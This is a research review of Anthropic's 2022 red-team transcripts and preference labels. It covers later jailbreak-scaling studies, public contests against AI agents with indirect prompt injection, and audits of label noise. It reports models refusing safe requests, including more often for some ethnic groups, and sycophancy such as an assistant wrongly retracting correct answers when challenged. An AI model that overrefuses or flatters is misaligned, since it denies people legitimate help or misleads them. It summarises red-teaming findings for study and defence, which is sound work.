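The researchers also mapped all the conversations, using the largest prompted model's internal activity to place similar ones close together. Requests for advice about violence seemed to work more often than attempts to get offensive language. The map also showed small groups of unexpected attacks, including some subtle attempts to get misinformation. A group of 916 attacks asked for personal information such as addresses and identity numbers. Some of the addresses the models gave were invented, but the researchers couldn't easily check the numbers. They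 removed every conversation that a search program flagged as containing personal information.

The tags show what workers thought of trying, which may differ from what the models were worst at. Anyone can try to make a chatbot say something racist, but few people know enough chemistry to ask a dangerous question about it. Testers now also prioritize different subjects from those that were most common in 2022. Artificial Analysis started its index with harms that nearly everyone condemns, and left bias out of the first version because the right response is often a matter of judgment.

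Ganguli and colleagues identified three gaps in their data:

- **Code.** The models had learned partly from Python programs, but the researchers found no attacks that asked for harmful software.
- **Expert subjects.** Some workers asked about bombs or illegal drugs, but the researchers didn't know if those workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one.
- **Role play.** Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when playing a malicious character, a type of attack missing from the released data.

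The second gap affects the results as well as the coverage, because a worker without training in chemistry may report success when the model has produced confident-sounding nonsense, or miss a dangerous answer that looks dull. The researchers suggested that specialist organizations test such subjects. The gaps also illustrate the February paper's argument about open-ended inputs, since hundreds of people trying to cause harm never tested one of the models' known skills.

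### The decision to release the transcripts

Companies have good reasons to keep this kind of data private, because it contains offensive text and shows their products failing. Anthropic's researchers published the data along with their reasoning.

The researchers expected others to use the transcripts to study how attacks work, build classifiers that detect harmful text, and automate some of the testing. The earlier BAD dataset had already proved useful in this way. Another reason to share the transcripts was that few universities could afford to repeat the work. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per conversation, and the researchers estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

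They worried most that somebody could train a deliberately harmful model on the data. A recent example was a chatbot that an independent developer released in June 2022, trained on posts from an online board notorious for racism. They also listed harm to people who read the transcripts, personal information their search had missed, and the possibility that attacks in the data would work on products already in use. Finally, they admitted that critics might pick out the worst examples and give Anthropic bad publicity.

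The researchers consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that offered language models, who generally thought the benefits of releasing the data outweighed the risks. Anthropic then released the conversations, ratings and scores, but not the preference model that produced the scores, so outsiders can't score new models the same way. The researchers regretted having to decide largely on their own and called for shared rules on publishing such data.

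The chatbot example somewhat supports their decision, since its developer needed nothing from Anthropic. The risk that attacks would work on other companies' products was harder to assess, because Anthropic could not test all of them.

### Size and resistance in later studies

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, called the 2022 trend a weak correlation and noted that three model sizes are too few to identify it clearly. They ran automated attacks on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. In most of their tasks, the model sorted text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

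Among models without safety training, larger ones were only sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. On spam, however, it worked better against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one.

Safety-trained models showed a clearer pattern. Howe and colleagues attacked several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of assistants from the Chinese company Alibaba, to make them answer harmful questions they had refused. Each larger model resisted better than the smaller ones. This matches the 2022 finding that size helps only models with the right training. The judge was a model from another company, OpenAI, which avoids the overlap in the 2022 study.

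Howe and colleagues also retrained their text classifiers on examples of successful attacks. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing power. Attackers kept an advantage at every model size, because attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. That advantage shrank as models grew, so defense could eventually require less computing power than attack if the trend continues.

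More recently, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) compared twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. A jailbreak is any technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Pal gave each model 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreaks.

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% |
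| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% |

Within each family, the larger models were much safer. Jailbreaks raised the share of attacks that succeeded by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and 11 for the largest, but much of that gap comes from their different starting points. The jailbreaks multiplied the odds of success, p / (1 − p) where p is the share of attacks that succeed, by about 18 for the smallest Qwen model and 8 for the largest, and by between 6 and 18 across all twelve models. Plain requests therefore ranked the models in nearly the right order, but made all of them look much safer than they were.

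The effect of size is less consistent across model families. Of the jailbreaks, 25% succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. That is less than half the rate for the slightly smaller Llama model. Against Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters, 41% succeeded. Pal also ran the small models in compressed form on a single computer and the large ones through commercial services, which may account for some of the apparent effect of size. The automatic judge also agreed less well with a human reader on the weaker models.

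Other studies find no benefit from model size. Tests with the widely used HarmBench set showed none within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, as Pal noted. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reached the same conclusion for seven models from five developers, but those models had only 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and differences in training could easily outweigh size in that range. Their ranking also depended on how the researchers measured success, which is a problem for the 2022 results too.

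*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports a case in which a larger model was easier to attack. One type of automated attack succeeded 33% of the time against a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% of the time against one with 32 billion. OpenAI's models showed less of this decline in resistance. The researchers attributed the difference to training, because many DeepSeek models had learned mainly from example answers, with little further work on safety. That would fit the 2022 study, in which models without training on human judgments did not become more resistant as they got larger.

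Red-team results also depend on the attacker's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. In a test with a fixed group of attackers, new models may therefore look safer only because they are more capable than those attackers. People with access to a stronger model could attack them more effectively.

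### Large public competitions

Public competitions have since tested commercial models on a much larger scale than the 2022 study. The targets are usually agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser and can do harm through their actions as well as their words. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, more than 45 times the number made by Anthropic's workers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes, with at least one against every model.

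Resistance to attack had little to do with a model's size or general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. In the contest, attacks through outside material that the agent read succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 6% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The 2022 experiment could not have revealed this weakness because Anthropic's crowdworkers could only type into the chat.

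The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from the same competition to compare resistance with scores on a difficult science exam. Exam scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

A later contest gave a similar result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and usually keep the user from noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models the link could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about the same on a science exam, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

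Within Anthropic's family, however, more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, but participants didn't know which models they were attacking, which limits any favoritism.

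### What makes some models harder to attack?

If ability explains so little, the differences most likely come from the developer's effort. The UK AI Security Institute reached this conclusion after two years of testing. Its experts have broken the safeguards of every system they tried, but some systems now take longer to break. On requests related to biological weapons, they needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Progress was much slower on other subjects. It was also much slower for models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove the refusals from those models.

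FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measured the same differences in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 to cover chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also under $300. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. All four were leading models of the same period, so size is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI warned that the figures assume an attacker with little skill, and that an expert could probably find many more ways past the safeguards.

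A developer can also release a new model without fixing the faults of the last one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, in every area tested. A published jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from training the model itself. Companies now add separate filters and monitoring systems to their best-protected models, and these can block harmful replies the model would otherwise give. The 2022 experiment tested the models alone, except in rejection sampling, where a preference model chose the replies. A commercial system can therefore be much harder to attack than Anthropic's 2022 assistants even if the underlying model is only somewhat better at refusing.

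In the newest figures, failure rates are low, but no model resists every attack. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons requests succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public challenge of November 2026, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, even at the 0.3% rate an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

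## How sound are the labels, and what has been built on them?

Both measures of harm in the red-team study, the workers' ratings and the harmlessness scores, depend on people's judgments. Those people often disagreed with one another and with Anthropic's researchers.

### How often people agreed

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 preference pairs and found that the two matched on about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. They called this agreement poor compared with similar projects. They had never screened workers for the quality of their choices.

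How many labels were wrong depends on how good the researchers' own judgment was. Suppose that one reply in each pair really is better, and that a worker and a researcher each recognize it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If workers and researchers were equally accurate and made errors independently, their 63% agreement would mean that about a quarter of the workers' labels were wrong. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be wrong 37% of the time. The true error rate may be lower, because the preference model did several percentage points worse on these pairs than on the full test set, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was a poor one.

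Labels this noisy can still train a useful preference model if the errors are random. If 90% of careful judges would prefer reply A, but a random quarter of all labels are flipped, 70% of the labels still favor A (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). The preference model learns a gap of about 0.8 points between the two scores instead of 2.2, but it still ranks A first. Something like this may have happened in 2022. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference model picked the better reply 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. Consistent errors in one direction are more dangerous, because the model learns them as preferences.

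For the red-team transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two raters agree on average, and Pₑ is how often they would agree if everyone gave ratings at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three reviewers who tagged each of 1,000 attacks also rated its success on the same 0 to 4 scale the attackers used. Kappa for the three reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as a success and the rest as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. They described this as "poor to fair agreement."

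Some of the first increase probably comes from the standard formula, which counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. The second increase suggests that attackers judged their own work differently from people who read it later. This matters because all the ratings in the comparison of models came from attackers.

If 35% of attacks succeed, as the workers reported, two raters labeling at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 then means that two people agreed on whether an attack had worked about 77% of the time. The 63% agreement on preference pairs corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26.

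### Whose judgments they were

Of the 324 attackers, 115 answered a demographic survey, and the demographics of the other 209 are unknown. The respondents were only slightly more likely to be white than the US population, but twice as likely to have a college degree (66% compared with 33%). They included ten Black people, three Asian people, one Hispanic person and two people aged 65 or over.

Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether people from different backgrounds attacked the models differently or had more success. Each attacker has a number in the released transcripts, so other researchers can test whether a result depends on a few of the roughly 50 people who made most of the attacks. The preference pairs are harder to check because each one records only one worker's choice. About 20 people produced most of the early pairs. If several of them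 shared a habit, such as rewarding confident answers, the resulting errors would not have averaged out.

### The 2025 audit

Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, carried out what they believed was the first outside audit of any preference dataset. They examined what the preference pairs contain, trained models on them, and surveyed how other researchers had used them.

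They found that the helpfulness half of the data is mostly about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness half is full of slurs and crime. Among words for groups of people, "young," "old" and "American" are more common in requests for help, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in attacks. A model could therefore learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign that something is wrong.

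The attacks varied widely. A clustering program sorted them into ten topics, including theft, privacy, drugs, racist language and one that the auditors called "irrelevant." One worker asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no label for severity, so the question about soup counts as much as one about violent crime, both in training and in testing.

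The auditors then read the replies that workers had judged less harmful, which a preference model is trained to score higher. They developed three categories from 400 conversations, then labeled a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations, about 4,200.

| Category | What the preferred reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
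| Unhelpful | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand, or asked for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the attack or expressed harmful opinions about a group | 43.7% |

In over two-fifths of the conversations, the worker could choose only between two harmful replies, which Chehbouni and colleagues called an "illusion of choice." This supports Bai and colleagues' suspicion that conversations designed to get worse would be poor material for teaching good behavior.

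How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the data. A preference model only has to rank the two replies, but a model trained to imitate the preferred ones would copy good behavior less than one time in eight. The categories are also somewhat rough, because the auditors labeled the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, and a request for more information is sometimes a sensible answer to a strange message.

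### What models learned from the pairs

For the training experiments, the auditors used three older models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, which had no extensive safety training that could confuse the results. They trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate preference model. The assistant's own probabilities supply the score:

r = β × log [ P(reply now) / P(reply at the start) ]

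Training then pushes the preferred reply's score above the other's, using the same formula for choices as Bai and colleagues. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how far the model must move from its starting point to raise a reply's score by one point. As in the original DPO work, the auditors first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, so the models did copy the bad replies among them.

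They trained three versions of each model: one on the helpfulness pairs alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset without prompts containing any of 50 words for groups of people. They then counted each version's refusals on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe requests | Refused unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
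| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness pairs made the models refuse far more unsafe requests, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of safe ones. Some of these refusals reflected confusion rather than caution. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone, often in sentences such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking." The program that counted refusals searched for phrases like "I'm sorry," so it would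 have counted many of these replies as refusals.

The auditors took 50 test prompts about discrimination and rewrote each for 50 groups. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older." This is the most worrying result, because an assistant like this would turn away harmless questions from or about some groups far more often than others. Training on the filtered data reduced refusals for almost every group, which fits the idea that the models had linked the words themselves with harm.

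The filter also removed many attacks, which left the models with fewer examples of refusing anything, so it is not a clean test of that idea. On XSTest, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell by nearly a third, but its refusals of unsafe ones also fell by a fifth. Pythia's refusals of safe requests rose slightly. Model size is another reason for caution, because Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that small models had the most trouble learning from helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together. A much larger model might not learn such a crude association from the same data.

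### How many labels are wrong?

Several teams have tried to estimate how many labels are wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten preference models on the data and averaged their outputs. The average disagreed with the human label for about 25% of the training pairs, and reversing the worst of these labels improved the results. *RLTHF* (2025) used a single preference model in the same way, also reversed 25% of the labels, and treated the resulting labels as the truth in all its experiments. Both figures match the error rate of about a quarter implied by the 63% agreement between workers and researchers in 2022, if the two groups were equally good judges.

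These counts are partly circular because the preference models were trained on the labels they were used to check. The models can flag a choice that goes against the general pattern, but not a mistake that most workers made.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a higher estimate, 39%. It refers to 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs. This suggests that it counts each reply separately, so its estimate may not be comparable with the others.

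Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people label 160 of the pairs again. The new labelers contradicted the original label in 25% of cases and judged both replies bad in another 25%. In one of the clear errors, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions, and the original worker preferred a reply that went on about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In other cases both replies were bad, and the interface gave workers no way to say so.

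*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers reversed more and more of the labels in four datasets. Models trained on Anthropic's pairs were among the quickest to start giving each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, which suggests that the labels were noisier to begin with. Some of that noise may come from reasonable disagreement rather than mistakes, because the two replies in Anthropic's pairs tend to be much more alike than those in other datasets, and people will disagree when choosing between near-identical replies.

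The most detailed search so far is by Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) at Google, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. For each pair, they measured the probability a language model gave the worker's choice, then measured it again after showing the model a similar pair with its label. They flagged a pair if examples from similar conversations made the worker's choice much less likely, or if the choice was very unlikely until they showed the model such an example. An AI judge then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

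In the test set, the AI judge confirmed errors in 191 of 450 flagged pairs. That rate can't be applied to the whole dataset because the method picks out suspicious pairs, and AI judges from different companies often disagreed about those pairs. When three judges agreed that a label was wrong, models trained for good behavior went against the label 87% to 95% of the time.

If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only 75%. The best preference model of 2022 matched workers' choices on 74% of the base batch and less on the later ones. Much of its apparent failure may therefore have come from the workers' inconsistency. A method that gains a point or two on this test may only have become better at predicting labeling mistakes.

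Correcting the labels has improved accuracy only slightly. When Song and colleagues repaired or removed the flagged training pairs and trained again, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points overall, and by a little over 3 points on the test pairs they had corrected. This is consistent with random errors, which weaken a preference model's scores more than they change its rankings.

### Do the labels reward flattery?

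A team at Anthropic found a systematic error in the labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether the helpfulness labels encouraged sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes.

They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in 15,000 of the pairs on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive each one was. For each feature i, they set φᵢ to 1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if there was no difference. Then they fitted the formula

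P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

in which αᵢ measures how much the workers rewarded feature i. With only these 23 numbers, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model.

Other things being equal, workers preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favored truthful replies. A small bias can still grow in training, because the assistant learns to do whatever raises its score.

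Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in five commercial assistants. When a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. But companies train assistants on many kinds of data, so these results can't be traced to the pairs released in 2022. The preference model for Claude 2 encouraged some forms of sycophancy and discouraged others.

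Recent work suggests that human preferences explain less of models' sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

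*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Plain language models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. This partly conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results, in which plain models gave up correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time. The two teams used different tests, and plain models are hard to test in conversation because they often write the user's questions themselves.

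Neither team used Anthropic's pairs, so the finding that workers rewarded agreement still holds. But the inference that such labels are the main reason assistants flatter people has become doubtful.

### What counts as a successful attack?

Anthropic asked its attackers how well they had done at making the assistant "say something bad," and let them decide what counted as bad. Researchers now mostly use software to judge success, but Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that the definition is often just as unclear. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring program.

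To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues attacked two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests each, then gave the same replies to eight automatic judges from those papers. One of the researchers also read the 1,040 replies to the first type of attack and judged 48 of them harmful, which puts the attack's success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

The judges reported attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. They all agreed on 928 of the replies, nearly all of them failed attacks, but they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human reader had counted as successes. One judge found Llama 2 more vulnerable than the other model, at 4.4% to 1.9%, although that gap could be chance. Another found Llama 2 less vulnerable, at 3.5% to 7.7%, so a researcher who used only one judge could have reported either model as safer.

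Some of the disagreement came from simple errors, such as OpenAI's moderation tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack, though a person may see that it would fool nobody. Wan and colleagues distinguished whether a model followed instructions from whether its output could hurt anyone.

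The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. Anthropic's researchers made a similar choice when they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes.

Large differences hold up despite these problems. Every judge gave a second type of attack, which disables a model's ability to refuse, a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the first. The small differences between models depend on the judge, and the effect of model size in the 2022 study appears on only one of the two measures. The test covered only two models and one set of requests, and the human labels came from one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

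### Is disagreement a fault?

Anthropic's researchers had warned about most of these problems. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to "define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. Ganguli and colleagues published a datasheet, a standard description of a dataset, with the red-team transcripts. In it, they called the success ratings subjective and the harmlessness scores noisy, and stated that the data do not cover all possible harms.

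A stronger defense is that people disagree because they want different things. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed, and attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjective questions, 29% to people looking for different qualities, and 37% to people setting different thresholds for the same quality. For example, some people like an assistant that answers at once, while others prefer it to ask what they need. Treating either preference as an error would only replace the workers' taste with someone else's.

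If so, the mistake was to keep only one label per pair. Later projects have kept more information. PRISM, which Yeh and colleagues describe, gathered the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyzes MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. In MultiPref, preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs. With data like these, a developer can see which choices are contested before deciding whose preference an assistant should follow.

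But not every disagreement reflects values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without a real opinion, or make one up on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the people who answered most inconsistently from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistent answers had not canceled out.

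Collecting more opinions therefore isn't enough to tell a value from a guess. Researchers would have to ask the same person more than once, and they can't make that distinction afterward from the 2022 pairs.

### Where the data went

Chehbouni and colleagues reported that the April paper had more than 1,000 citations and that developers had trained over 200 public models on the preference pairs. They read 100 of the most prominent papers that cite it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the pairs to compare methods of learning from preferences or mentioned the work only as background.

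About half of the papers said that making models safe involves a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax." The auditors objected that much of the trade-off comes from vague aims and poor data. No principle requires a model to refuse a safe question because it names an ethnic group. It is also odd to draw the idea of a tax from the April paper, which found almost no loss of ability in its larger models.

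DPO is the clearest case of reuse. The method's inventors tested it on these pairs, and Chehbouni and colleagues chose it because it had outperformed other methods on them. DPO has since become a common alternative to RLHF, so some of the early evidence for a widely used technique is that it agreed better with labels, perhaps a quarter of which are wrong. These errors make small differences between DPO and other methods hard to interpret, though they don't make DPO worse, since the other methods were tested against the same labels.

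The auditors describe a looser connection to the best-known commercial models. They credit the dataset with introducing the joint goals of helpfulness and harmlessness, which Meta later used in training Llama 2 and Google in training Gemini. This is evidence of the idea's influence rather than the data's, because a company can adopt those goals and collect its own labels.

According to Anthropic's datasheet, people should use the transcripts only for research and for building classifiers that detect harm, and should not train more harmful models on them or treat them as a complete list of harms or attacks. Bai and colleagues advised anyone who wants to train a safer assistant to collect a different kind of data from the harmlessness pairs, in which workers mostly choose the better reply.

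Researchers have kept using the pairs anyway. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls them "a standard benchmark for alignment research" and uses about 70,000 for training and 3,800 for testing. Song and colleagues (2026) included the pairs because others still rely on them to judge new models.

Teams now tend to prepare their own versions of the data. One removes long conversations, another reverses a quarter of the labels, and a third repairs only the pairs its software has flagged, so results that appear to come from the same test may come from different ones. An official correction is unlikely, at least for the transcripts. According to the datasheet, Anthropic hosts them but does not maintain them and will leave them as they are.

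## Which policies did the papers ask for, and what became of them?

Ganguli and colleagues ended the February paper with five proposals for companies, governments and researchers. The August paper on red teaming added two more, both about agreeing on common practices. The researchers expected companies to keep building and releasing larger models despite the risks, so most of the proposals are ways either to find harms before release or to change what companies gain by releasing early.

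| Proposal | Reason | Suggested steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for academics (February) | Companies build most large models, so outsiders are poorly placed to study their problems | Free or heavily subsidized national computing services |
| Better red teaming (February) | Open-ended models can have harmful behaviors that nobody has thought to test for | In-house teams that publish their methods, prizes for finding faults, automated attacks |
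| New governance and regulation (February) | Companies have strong reasons to release models they don't fully understand | Outside oversight of release decisions, board seats for civil society or academia, voluntary practices that later become law |
| Better evaluation tools (February) | Fixed tests measure only known abilities | Grants for software and tests that search for new abilities |
| Research into abrupt capabilities (February) | Nobody knew how often they occur or what signs precede them | A systematic study, and research into models' internal workings |
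| Shared norms on how to red team (August) | Anthropic had worked out its method in isolation | A community from several disciplines that agrees on who should attack, how to protect them and what counts as success |
| Shared norms on publishing results (August) | Findings can embarrass the organization that publishes them | A neutral forum for discussing what to release |

Governments were already working on some of these proposals. The US government had set up a task force on research computing in June 2021, and the European Commission had proposed a law on AI. The February paper mentions both. The paper may therefore have had no influence on later events that match its proposals.

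### Computing power for universities

About ten years before the February paper, a graduate student trained AlexNet, then one of the larger AI models, on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. Training GPT-3 cost several million. In early 2022, the largest language models that anyone could freely download had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, while companies had built models with up to 530 billion.

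Ganguli and colleagues argued that governments could afford to narrow the gap in computing power between companies and academics. They put the cost of training a leading model at $1 million to $10 million, compared with $5 billion for building the Large Hadron Collider. They conceded that giving more groups this much computing power could increase some risks, since more developers would have to coordinate on safety, but they thought academics had much less reason than companies to put their models on the market.

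The main American response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order by President Biden, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. More than 25 private partners contributed, and by September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF.

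The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). The foundation is instead turning it into a lasting program and has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Congress has not yet written the program into law, though a House committee has approved a bill that would (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026).

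The award is $7 million a year, about the February paper's estimate of the cost of training a single leading model in 2022. This comparison somewhat understates the program's resources, because the money pays for coordination, training and support, while agencies and companies supply most of the computers. Still, the program is far too small to let universities compete with companies in building models. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

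Outside researchers now lack information about the models as well as computing power. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their most expensive systems. In 2022 Anthropic gave the size of every model it compared, but an outside researcher couldn't repeat those comparisons on the company's current models, even with unlimited computing power from the government.

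### Red teaming becomes public policy

In its February paper, Anthropic urged developers to publish their red teaming techniques, datasets and policy choices. It published its own in unusual detail in the August paper. Governments took up red teaming in 2023.

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to public attack at DEF CON, a large annual security conference. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) described the event, held that August, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. More than 2,200 people, about seven times as many as in Anthropic's study, attacked models from eight organizations, including Anthropic. Each had 50 minutes to attempt some of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful.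 The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 attempts, and over 1,000 succeeded.

Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen their own topics, but the DEF CON organizers set every challenge in advance. This made the results easier to judge but kept the exercise from uncovering types of fault that nobody had anticipated. Some participants said it therefore wasn't really red teaming.

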